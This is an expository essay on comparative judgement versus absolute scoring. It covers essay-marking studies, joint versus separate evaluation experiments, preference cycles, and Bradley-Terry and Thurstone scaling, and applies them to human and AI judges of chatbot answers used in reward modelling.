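Researchers in education have come closer to isolating the effect of comparing. In a method called "comparative judgement", examiners compare many pairs of essays, and a statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry, turns the results into a score for each essay. Besides using comparisons, this method differs from ordinary marking in that several people judge each essay, they decide quickly and on an overall impression, and the model puts all the results on one scale. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) asked how well ordinary marks would do with the same number of judgments and the same model.

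They had 150 essays of about 500 words from an English exam that students in England usually take at 16. In one earlier study, 16 examiners had compared random pairs of these essays, so that each essay appeared in 13.4 comparisons on average. In another, 17 different examiners had each marked all 150 essays out of 40. Benton and Gallacher made artificial comparisons out of those marks:

1. Take one of the real comparisons, such as judge 10 comparing essays 108 and 20.
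2. Look up the marks that marker 10, who is a different person, gave to essays 108 and 20.
3. Record the essay with the higher mark as the winner, or pick one at random if the marks are equal.
4. Do the same for every real comparison, then use a statistical model to turn the wins into scores, as in a real study.

The artificial comparisons differ from the real ones mainly in that the marker did not compare the essays. They involve the same pairs of essays and the same number of judgments. Each uses two marks from one person, so the marker's leniency cancels, as it does in a real comparison.

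Benton and Gallacher tested the scores by correlating them with the same students' coursework in English and their results in English literature, and called this correlation predictive value. The adjusted marks in the table are corrected for leniency and spread by subtracting each examiner's average mark and dividing by that examiner's standard deviation.

| Source of the scores | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
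|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One adjusted mark | 1 | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Average of two marks | 2 | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Average of two adjusted marks | 2 | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Artificial comparisons | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| Average of all 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |

Real comparisons predicted the students' other results better than a single mark. But artificial comparisons predicted them about as well as real ones, slightly worse for coursework and slightly better for literature. Benton and Gallacher conclude that there is "nothing magical" about putting two essays side by side. A simple adjustment for the marker also removed a third of the advantage over single marks for coursework and half of it for literature.

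The test used results from fewer than 130 students, so differences of 0.01 or 0.04 could easily be due to chance, and it could have missed a modest benefit from comparing. Collecting the marks for the artificial comparisons also took about four times as long as making the real ones, because an examiner spent about 7 minutes marking one essay but 3.5 minutes comparing two. (The 7 minutes is a rough figure from a questionnaire given to examiners, while software timed the comparisons.) On the other hand, the examiners who compared had experience of marking this exam, and the 17 markers had none.

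Averaging two adjusted marks took 14 minutes per essay and predicted at least as well as real comparisons, which took 23.5 minutes. Quick comparisons did match slow, careful marks that had been converted into wins and losses, and one could read that result in favour of comparing. But the conversion is unnecessary and discards the size of every difference.

The exam's principal examiner marked all 150 essays once, and these marks had correlations of 0.608 and 0.692, higher than those for the scores from 16 people's comparisons. The examiner's expertise may explain this, but so may having one person mark every essay, since any leniency would then affect all of them equally.

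Benton and Gallacher argued that "fancy statistics" explained much of comparative judgement's apparent advantage. In response, *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* (Jones, 2025) reanalysed published studies using raw scores from the comparisons instead of scores from the model. Reliability and validity were lower in only about one-fifth of cases.

Comparisons therefore usually work without much statistical adjustment, as we would expect if comparing already cancels the leniency that has to be removed from marks separately. But Jones's result doesn't explain why artificial comparisons did as well as real ones when Benton and Gallacher used a model for both.

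### Quick scores for the same number of hours

Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested quick, rough scoring as an alternative to detailed marking, with 15 examiners and essays from a similar exam. In the quick method, examiners scored each essay from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, for a total out of ten. Under the usual mark scheme, examiners also choose an exact mark within each level. Leaving out this step cut the time per essay from 8.92 minutes to 3.13. Comparing a pair of essays took 3.65 minutes.

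Here predictive value is the correlation with the student's mark for a similar essay in another exam. The table gives the time examiners would need for 1,000 essays.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick score | 1 | 52 | 0.62 |
| Quick score | 2 | 104 | 0.68 |
| Comparison | 4 | 122 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary mark | 1 | 149 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
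| Quick score | 3 | 157 | 0.71 |
| Comparison | 8 | 243 | 0.69 |
| Quick score | 5 | 261 | 0.73 |
| Comparison | 10 | 304 | 0.71 |
| Comparison | about 19 | 568 | 0.74 |

One quick score per essay predicted about as well as four comparisons and took less than half the time. Three quick scores matched ten comparisons in about half the time. Enough comparisons raised predictive value to 0.74, the highest in the experiment, but took more than twice as long as five quick scores, which reached 0.73.

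Comparisons are inefficient here because an examiner who has read two essays reports only which is better, while one who gives an essay 7 out of 10 also places it relative to every other essay they have scored. Walland and Benton averaged the quick scores without correcting for examiners' leniency, so a correction might have made the scores even more useful.

The differences between quick scores and comparisons were not statistically significant. Examiners judged different essays under each method, because recognising an essay might have made them faster. The researchers matched the sets by their original marks, but separate sets make small differences harder to detect. Only three or more quick scores, or about 19 comparisons, did significantly better than one ordinary mark. The researchers removed one examiner's comparisons because they didn't fit with everyone else's, but kept all the quick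 scores.

Examiners also varied in speed. One typically took 38 seconds to compare a pair and another took six and a half minutes, so the number of hours would depend a good deal on whom an exam board hired. The exam used to test predictive value had ordinary marks, which might have favoured scores over comparisons. A follow-up study scored that exam by comparisons instead and found that this made no difference.

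Three rough scores would be unlikely to do this well if trained people were poor at absolute judgment. But this doesn't show that quick scores are generally better than comparisons.

### Why high reliability can mislead

Walland and Benton also asked examiners to rank packs of ten essays. This method had the highest reliability coefficient in the experiment, 0.92, but a predictive value of only 0.64. The essays in that set were also somewhat harder to predict from ordinary marks, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the two figures show why we can't judge a method by its reliability coefficient alone.

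Reports on comparative judgement usually give a figure called scale separation reliability. It is

(variance of the scores − average squared error of the scores) / variance of the scores

If the essays' scores have a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 1, a quarter of the variance is noise and the coefficient is 0.75.

*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* cites a review of 16 exercises in which this coefficient ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than is usual for marking essays. But the coefficient describes final scores built from many judgments, while figures for ordinary marking usually describe one mark, so the difference isn't strong evidence for comparing. In Walland and Benton's experiment, the coefficient for comparisons was 0.38 with four comparisons per essay and 0.87 with about 19. For quick scores, their measure of reliability was 0.63 with one score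 per essay and 0.90 with five. They calculated the two measures differently, so the exact values aren't comparable, but both depend heavily on the number of judgments per essay.

The coefficient can also be wrong. Some projects use adaptive pairing, in which software uses the results so far to match essays that seem close in quality, so that examiners don't waste time on obvious choices. When another group of examiners compared the same 150 essays with adaptive pairing, the coefficient was 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairing. But Benton and Gallacher found that the adaptive scores predicted the students' other results less well, with correlations of 0.512 and 0.578, against 0.572 and 0.611 for random pairing. If adaptive pairing had removed nearly all the noise, its scores should have predicted those results better.

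*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliability coefficients above 0.8 even from random data. A likely reason is that the software pairs essays with similar scores. Suppose every judge decides by tossing a coin. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, so the software matches them with other lucky winners. Half of them win again, and the model gives them extra credit for beating high-scoring opponents. Lucky winners rarely meet unlucky losers, so few results contradict the growing gap between them. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula counts much of this spread as real differences in quality.

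Researchers can check a reliability coefficient by splitting the judges into two random groups, calculating separate scores from each group's comparisons, and correlating the two sets of scores. Because each group supplies only half of the data, the correlation is somewhat too low. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of comparisons and concluded that scale separation reliability is a reasonable stand-in for agreement between judges, but that researchers should require 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. They also cite an earlier analysis of 49 datasets, in which reaching 0.7 took 10 to 14 comparisons per item and reaching 0.9 took 26 to 37.

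### Does agreement among experts make a score valid?

Some advocates of comparative judgement treat agreement between judges as evidence of validity as well as reliability. Alastair Pollitt, who brought the method into educational assessment in England, asked in 2009 whether many judges agreeing isn't "the best evidence for validity we could ask for". Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs call this the "intrinsic validity" argument in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*. On this view, a scoring rubric imposes one person's idea of quality, while comparisons let experts apply their own, and the combined result is valid because it represents what the experts think.

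Critics object that the argument depends on who counts as an expert, which its supporters rarely define. Projects also often discard judges who disagree too much with the rest, but if those judges are experts, it is unclear why their disagreement should count as error. Different groups can also each agree among themselves while valuing different things. In one study of students' reports on a chemistry experiment, the reliability coefficient was 0.893 when students compared the reports and 0.874 when teachers did. But the students cared more about factual recall and the teachers more about scientific explanation, a difference that can't be inferred from the two coefficients.

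Jones and Inglis (2023) replied in a university blog post, *The validity of comparative judgement*, because the journal that had published the critique doesn't accept responses. They agreed that intrinsic validity would be a poor basis for reforming exams but denied ever relying on it, and pointed to their own studies testing whether the method works. In several of these, scores from comparisons correlated with ordinary marks, exam grades or teachers' estimates. Secondary-school students' scores on mathematics tasks reflected their numeracy but not their writing skill, although in primary schools writing skill mattered too.

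Expertise seems to matter as well. Postgraduates who hadn't studied mathematics since they were 16 compared mathematical work unreliably, and their scores agreed only modestly with those of research mathematicians. Kelly and colleagues cited other studies in which untrained judges did about as well as experts, so how much expertise judges need probably depends on the task.

The reply gives good reasons to think that comparisons can produce valid scores. It doesn't address the critique's other claim, that nobody in the field has properly shown that people are better at comparing than at scoring. A high correlation between comparisons and marks wouldn't show that people are better at comparing, since it could arise if both methods worked equally well.

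### Where the gain comes from

The results for the 150 essays show roughly how much each factor contributes. A single mark had a correlation of 0.540 with literature results. Adjusting for the marker added 0.036, and averaging the adjusted mark with a second one added another 0.070. Averaging all 17 marks brought the correlation to 0.740. Using real comparisons instead of artificial ones lowered the correlation by 0.039 for the essays but raised it by 0.010 for coursework. For these examiners, the number of judgments mattered most, statistical adjustment helped a little, and comparing itself had no clear effect.

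Comparisons are usually fast, which makes it practical to collect many judgments. In one study of primary-school writing, comparisons among the faster half of the sample took 3 minutes 15 seconds on average, while marking a script in detail took an estimated 15 to 20 minutes. In the chemistry study, a comparison took 33 seconds and marking a report took 51. But much of the time saved may come from dropping the detailed mark scheme, which can be done without comparing. Walland and Benton's examiners became almost three times as fast when they only had to choose a level.

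In Shah and colleagues' experiments, comparing did seem to help, and leniency, checklists and extra judgments can't explain the gain. Part of it may come from tied scores, and part from asking untrained participants for unfamiliar numbers, such as the frequency of a piano note. Benton and Gallacher's examiners, by contrast, had a mark scheme and spent twice as long marking one essay as others spent comparing two.

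If much of the benefit of comparing comes from not having to choose a number, comparing should help most when people have no clear idea what the numbers mean. Training, a mark scheme and more time could then reduce the same error without comparing. This would reconcile the two results, but the experiments differ in so many ways that it remains a guess.

Crowdworkers who judge unfamiliar answers are probably more like Shah's participants, while specialists who have scored hundreds of similar answers are more like the examiners. A developer could test which method suits a particular group by having some members give quick overall scores and others make comparisons for the same number of hours. After adjusting the scores for each rater, the developer could check which method's results better match the known quality of the answers.

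## Does comparing change what people value?

People may look for different things when they compare items than when they score them, although counting mistakes against a known order assumes they look for the same thing. Someone who sees two items together may give weight to a feature they would have ignored in either item alone. Ratings and comparisons can then disagree even if people make no random errors.

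Psychologists distinguish joint evaluation, in which a person sees the items side by side, from separate evaluation, in which each person sees only one. The terms refer only to what people see, whatever type of answer they give. In the first experiments below, people named a price for every item they saw, whether alone or together, so a change in the type of answer can't explain the results.

### A torn dictionary and some broken saucers

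In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, and the rest saw only one. In another experiment, students set a salary for a programmer who would work in a special language called KY. One candidate had better grades, and the other had written more KY programs.

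These options involve a trade-off, so neither order is plainly wrong. *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998) removed the trade-off. In the experiment, 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken. Even without the broken pieces, the larger set had seven more than the smaller one.

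| What people priced | Average price when seen alone | Average price when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary with 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary with 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |
| Programmer with a 4.9 grade average, 10 programs | $32,700 | $31,200 |
| Programmer with a 3.0 grade average, 70 programs | $26,800 | $33,200 |
| Dinner set with 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |
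| Dinner set with 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |

The order reverses in all three cases. The $4 gap between the dictionaries seen alone could be due to chance, but the reversal as a whole almost certainly isn't. For the dinnerware, people who saw one set at a time would have paid about $9 more for the set worth less.

### What the second item adds

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. A student knows that more entries are better, but not whether 20,000 is a lot for a music dictionary. A torn cover looks bad without any comparison, so it largely decides the price when the student sees only one dictionary. A student who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries, and gives the number of entries more weight. Similarly, few people know what 31 pieces of dinnerware should cost, but anyone can see that broken saucers are a defect.

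If this is right, telling people what counts as a good value for an attribute should have much the same effect as showing them a second item. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a test of this with 202 students and two CD players. One player held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

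| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | Price of the better-sounding player | Price of the 20-disc player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Alone | $222 | $177 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Together | $222 | $186 |

The reversal disappeared when students knew the range. Those who saw one player at a time now put the two in the same order as those who saw both together.

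The kind of reference matters too. In a related experiment, 294 students rated a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's score on an unfamiliar test. Without further information, they rated applicants who scored 1,100 and 1,400 almost the same, at 5.1 and 5.8. When the students knew that the average score was 1,250, they distinguished applicants above the average from those below it, but hardly distinguished 1,300 from 1,400. When they knew the lowest and highest scores instead, their ratings rose steadily with the applicant's score, from 3.0 to 8.3.

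A developer could therefore give raters some of the benefit of a comparison while showing them one answer at a time. For example, a rater who has seen a very thorough answer and a very thin one to the same question has a better basis for judging how thorough a third one is. The students' results suggest that showing only a typical answer would help less.

The explanation assumes that people know whether more or less of something is better, as they do with entries and distortion. If two chatbot answers give different doses of a medicine, seeing them together reveals the conflict but not which dose is right.

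### Should we trust the judgment made alone or together?

Hsee argued that the choice between joint and separate evaluation depends on the purpose, even though the dinnerware experiment seems to favor joint evaluation. People who see both options are more likely to identify the one that is objectively better. But separate evaluation may better predict which option people will enjoy more, because they usually experience one at a time. For example, a critic choosing between two versions of a novel may rely on differences that readers, who will see only one version, would never notice.

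Hsee and Zhang (2004) coined the term "distinction bias" for people's tendency, when comparing options, to overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who has only one of them. They asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems and to rate how happy they would be from 1 to 9. One group rated four possible sales figures together, while four other groups rated one each.

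| Copies sold | Happiness when rated alone | Happiness when rated together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 7.14 | 3.34 |
| 160 | 7.57 | 6.26 |
| 240 | 7.86 | 8.54 |

Students who saw one figure responded mainly to whether anyone had bought the book. Going from 80 copies to 240 added only 0.7 points, compared with 5.2 for students who saw all four figures. Hsee and Zhang argue that people who see one value can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or bad.

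Part of the 5.2 points may come from how people use the scale. Someone who rates four outcomes on one scale is likely to spread the ratings across it, as range-frequency theory predicts, even if they don't expect to feel so differently about the outcomes.

Another of their experiments is less open to this objection because people had to choose. Students in China could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate, whether they were choosing for themselves or for other students. But among students who were given one option without knowing about the other, those with the success and the smaller chocolate were much happier (2.41 versus −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4). People choosing for others correctly expected the failure to feel worse, but wrongly expected the larger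 chocolate to give more pleasure than the smaller one.

The effect disappeared when Hsee and Zhang replaced the sales figures with grades from A to D, probably because students know what a B means without seeing a C next to it. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the experiments and found the same pattern for the poems. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

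A chatbot user normally sees one answer, but a person who compares answers for a developer sees them side by side. Suppose two answers are correct, but one gives eight examples and the other six. The judge may prefer the one with eight, while a user who got six would not miss the other two. Training on many such choices could make answers longer without making users happier.

Now suppose that one answer leaves out a warning about mixing two medicines. The user who gets that answer won't notice the omission either, and may be satisfied. A judge who sees both answers is much more likely to notice it. Unlike the missing examples, which are almost certainly harmless, the missing warning could hurt the user.

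Whether a user would notice a difference is therefore a reasonable test for tone and layout, but a bad one for accuracy and safety. The experiments can't show which differences ought to count. *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Sunstein, 2018) makes a similar point about consumer choice, politics and law, where the findings leave open whether either way of evaluating is reliable.

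### Ratings and comparisons of the same AI answers

An early study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), tested how often ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers disagree. It used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen saw the pairs and chose the better answer or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combined the verdicts of three. The researchers used the ratings to order the answers in each pair and checked that order against the comparisons.

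The two methods gave the same result on 40.6% of pairs, so the paper reports that they disagree about 60% of the time. Most of these disagreements, 45% of all pairs, had a tie under one method and a winner under the other. The methods gave opposite winners on 14.2% of pairs. When both gave a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time.

Some of this disagreement must be noise. Bansal and colleagues also found 62.7% agreement between one person's comparisons and the combined verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons is about 63%, so changing the method altered the verdict roughly as much as changing the person did. Verdicts that combine three people should be steadier than one person's, so there may still be a real difference between the methods, but it is probably much smaller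 than the 60% disagreement rate implies.

The workers' explanations don't show a clear cause. In one example, workers who compared answers liked one for its density, while workers who rated answers marked it down for being dense. The abstract describes a case with the opposite pattern. The answers the methods disagreed on also tended to be closer in quality, where carelessness or a small shift in emphasis can change the verdict.

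A further test separated seeing two answers from having to choose between them. Annotators saw both answers together but rated each from 1 to 7. The order these ratings gave differed from the order given by separate ratings on 58% of pairs. This is what we would expect if seeing the other answer changes the judgment, though noise could produce much of it too. (The description of this test leaves open whether the annotators were people or the AI model GPT-3.5.)

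Whether people rated or compared answers also affected which training data looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to new questions. People judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. They conclude that each way of testing favours the matching way of training. The 0.7-point gap is weak evidence that testing with ratings favours training on ratings, but a developer who tested only with comparisons would have seen a clear advantage for training on comparisons that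 ratings didn't confirm.

### Length, formatting and a confident tone

If judges share a preference for a surface feature such as length, comparing answers doesn't remove it and might strengthen it. A slightly more confident tone may go unnoticed when a judge reads an answer alone but stand out next to a more cautious answer, especially when the judge can't tell which is right.

There is little evidence from people. Yang and colleagues found that lawyers' choices shifted towards the weaker answer after it became the longer one, but they tested this only with comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found that their workers didn't prefer longer answers. Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings didn't rise with length. But those answers were all short, so length had less chance to affect the workers' judgments.

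*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the effect of formatting by showing people pairs of answers, one of which used headers, bullet points and bold type. People chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, but with only two people and 30 pairs, that result is compatible with no preference. Four of the five AI judges that saw the same pairs favoured formatting more than the people did, and the fifth, GPT-4o, favoured it about as much. This test too used only comparisons, so it can't show whether formatting would have affected ratings less.

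*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) directly tested both methods with AI judges. Four AI models judged pairs of chatbot answers, and another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. Its instructions forbade changing any facts, even to correct a mistake. When the judges compared the answers again, they changed their preference in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the preference implied by the scores changed in only 9%.

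In another part of the study, a program could check whether each answer followed its formatting instructions. When two answers did so equally well, the judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When comparing the two directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although they were allowed to. When they preferred one of two equally good answers, it was often because of tone.

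Tripathi and colleagues tested whether tone has little effect on scores only because scores are too crude to reflect much. They paired an answer that followed all the instructions with one that broke one, two or three. Before any rewriting, scoring and comparing both usually identified the better answer, especially when the worse one broke several instructions. After rewriting made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when it broke only one or two instructions. Scores stayed about as accurate as before, so they did reflect real differences between the answers.

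The judges were open models from 2024, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and newer models may behave differently. We also can't infer from the results how people would behave. An AI judge has no memory of earlier answers unless the developer supplies them, and it doesn't get bored, so it may lose less than a person does by scoring answers one at a time.

If each method can miss what the other detects, a project could use both. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) warns that fluency, formatting or a confident tone may decide which medical answer even human experts prefer. Its evaluation system, MOOVE, therefore keeps the experts' scores on separate criteria as well as their choices, so researchers can look for cases where the preferred answer scored worse on a criterion such as safety.

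### Preferences that go round in a circle

If someone prefers A to B and B to C, we expect them to prefer A to C. In 1969, Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* described experiments designed to make people violate this rule consistently. In one of them, people chose between gambles that offered a smaller prize with a better chance of winning. Three of the gambles were:

- A: a 29% chance of $5.00
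- C: a 38% chance of $4.50
- E: a 46% chance of $4.00

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) show how a simple rule produces a cycle of preferences. Suppose a person picks the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise picks the one with the larger prize. The chances for gambles A and C differ by 9 points, so the person picks A, which has the larger prize. The chances for C and E differ by 8 points, so the person picks C for the same reason. But the chances for A and E differ by 17 points, so the person picks E over A, despite preferring A to C and C to E.

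The same thing can happen with three chatbot answers. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer is better on more criteria, and the answers rank as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

A judge compares answers in pairs and picks the one that is better on at least two of three criteria. A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone. The judge has applied the rule correctly, yet no ranking agrees with all three choices. Scores can't form a cycle, so giving each answer a single score must contradict at least one of the choices.

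Researchers disagree about how often people really have cyclic preferences. Ranyard and Taylor write in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky's results with gambles, but later research cast doubt on them. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that unambiguous evidence was still lacking.

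One difficulty is that ordinary mistakes also produce cycles. Suppose a judge has a perfectly consistent ranking of three items but gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Two patterns of mistakes give a cycle. Either only the choice between the best and worst items is wrong, with probability e(1 − e)², or that choice is right and the other two are wrong, with probability e²(1 − e). Together these come to

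e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

A judge who is wrong 10% of the time would therefore produce cycles in 9% of triples. Tripathi and colleagues found violations in 7.6% of cases for one AI judge and 10.8% for another, which mistakes alone could roughly explain. To distinguish mistakes from real cycles, researchers can have a judge repeat the same three comparisons many times. The most frequent choices in each pair should form a consistent ranking if mistakes caused the cycle, and should still form a cycle if it is real.

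## What does a comparison leave out, and how much can many comparisons recover?

Even if a judge's choices form a consistent ranking, they reveal only the order of the items. The judgment "A is better than B" leaves out at least five things. Each row of the table describes two situations that would produce that judgment.

| What the comparison leaves out | One situation | Another situation |
|---|---|---|
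| How large the difference is | A is a copy of B with one comma corrected | A answers the question and B is about something else |
| Whether either answer is good enough | Both answers could go to a customer | Both give a wrong dose, and A does so more politely |
| How the difference weighs against differences on other questions | The question is which film to watch, and A has the better suggestion | The question is which fuse to fit, and B's suggestion could start a fire |
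| Why the judge chose A | A is more accurate | A is shorter |
| Whether the judge had a preference at all, if ties are not allowed | The judge clearly preferred A | The judge saw no difference and picked A at random |

Asking more people to compare the same two answers won't show whether either answer is good enough, or why people chose one over the other. It can reveal indifference, since people who pick at random will split about evenly. Whether it can reveal the size of a difference depends on how often people make mistakes.

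How much better one result is than another matters most when the outcome of a choice is uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes an AI system that must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic. Say the risky action succeeds 95% of the time. If a good result is worth 10, a mediocre one 5 and a catastrophe 0, the risky action is worth 9.5 on average and is the better choice. If a mediocre result is worth 9.8 instead, the safe action is better.

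A judge who never makes mistakes would choose good over mediocre and mediocre over catastrophic under both sets of values, so even a million more comparisons wouldn't help us tell the two sets apart. The same holds for any change to the scores that preserves their order. If g is a strictly increasing function, then u(A) > u(B) exactly when g(u(A)) > g(u(B)), so we can't tell from error-free choices whether the scores are u or g(u).

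For some purposes this doesn't matter. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order if its job is to pick the best one.

### How mistakes reveal size

Real judges make mistakes, usually more often when two items are close. The share of choices each item receives therefore provides some information about the gap between them.

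Thurstone's law of comparative judgment turns that share into a distance. In its simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, impressions of every item vary by the same amount σ, and the errors on two items are unrelated. The law then becomes

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ² + σ²) = 1.41 × σ × x₁₂

where x₁₂ is again the share of choices for the first item, converted into standard deviations. The scale has no unit of its own, so Thurstone used σ as the unit, which leaves S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 × x₁₂. If judges pick the first specimen 76% of the time, x₁₂ is 0.71 and the two specimens are one unit apart.

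The Bradley-Terry model starts from a formula for the chance of choosing A:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Dividing P by 1 − P gives the odds of choosing A, which come to e^(r_A − r_B). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

The gap between the scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds, or log odds. If A wins 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, or 1.10.

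| Share of choices for the better item | Gap under Bradley-Terry | Gap under Case V |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 4.37 |

The two columns use different units, so only ratios within each column can be compared. The gap implied by a 99.9% share is 17 times that implied by a 60% share under Bradley-Terry, but 12 times under Case V. Sun and colleagues show that the models differ only in what they assume about annotators' errors. Thurstone's model assumes that the difference between the errors on two answers follows a bell curve, while Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic distribution, which looks similar but has more extreme values. The relative size of a large gap therefore depends partly on which curve the analyst picks.

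Thurstone openly defined the scale as the spacing that makes impressions follow a bell curve, rather than claiming that they follow one on some scale in the mind. He thought the definition was testable, because the same spacing would have to work for all the items.

Both models also imply that the gaps between scores add up, which we can check. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should beat C about 90% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 91% under Case V. If A beats C only 75% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results in either model.

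### Scores without a zero

Both formulas contain only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, proves that in reward modeling, adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to just one prompt also changes no predicted preference.

Subtracting one score from another makes sense only within a pool of items that comparisons link together, directly or through other items. For example, comparisons of two answers about wine stains might give scores of 2 and 1, while comparisons of two answers about a child's fever give 0 and −3. We can't conclude that the better wine answer is better than either fever answer, because adding 50 to both fever scores would fit the choices just as well.

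One remedy is to have people compare answers to different prompts, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in keeping to one prompt. But even when comparisons link every item in the pool, the resulting scale has no point that means "good enough". To set one, someone has to judge at least one item on its own.

Scores from different judges have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used several AI judges to rate models on the Elo scale, which is used in chess and also depends only on differences between ratings. They fitted a separate set of ratings for each judge and warn that these sets don't share a scale. A model rated 900 by one judge and 700 by another didn't necessarily impress the first judge more.

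### A unit made of noise

The size of a unit depends on how noisy the judges are. If we write the noise into the Bradley-Terry formula, it becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^−((w_A − w_B) / σ))

The choices depend only on the gap divided by σ, so a large gap with noisy judges looks the same as a small gap with careful ones. If careful judges choose A 90% of the time, the estimated gap is 2.20. Judges with twice as much noise would choose A 75% of the time, giving an estimated gap of 1.10 for the same two answers.

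This would be harmless if noise shrank every gap by the same proportion, but some kinds of carelessness shrink large gaps proportionally more. If judges guess at random on one comparison in five, a 99% share becomes 89% and a 60% share becomes 58%. The larger gap falls from 4.60 to 2.11 and the smaller one from 0.41 to 0.32, so the larger gap goes from 11 times the smaller one to less than 7 times.

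People also differ in how reliably they see the same difference. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gaps were known and ranged from zero to three steps. The log odds of a correct choice rose by 2.70 per step for the sharpest participant and by 0.45 for the least sharp. With a one-step gap, the sharpest would be right about 94% of the time and the least sharp about 61%.

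Items also differ in how hard they are to judge. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) argues against the common assumption that two differences are equal if people notice them equally often. In its first example, three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, get better in that order but also harder to judge. Impressions of A have a spread of 1, those of B 1.5 and those of C 2.25. B is 1 unit better than A, and C is 1.5 units better than B. Judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, even though the gap between B and C is 50% larger.

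In his other example, B and C are equally good and both are better than A, but C is harder to judge. Judges might prefer B to A 90% of the time and C to A only 75% of the time. Bradley-Terry would put B twice as far above A as C is, even though judges who compare B with C directly split evenly. Thurstone thought it was safe to assume equal spreads for identical-looking weights, but hardly safe for English compositions. The spreads surely differ for chatbot answers too, since a one-line answer is easier to judge than a page of legal reasoning.

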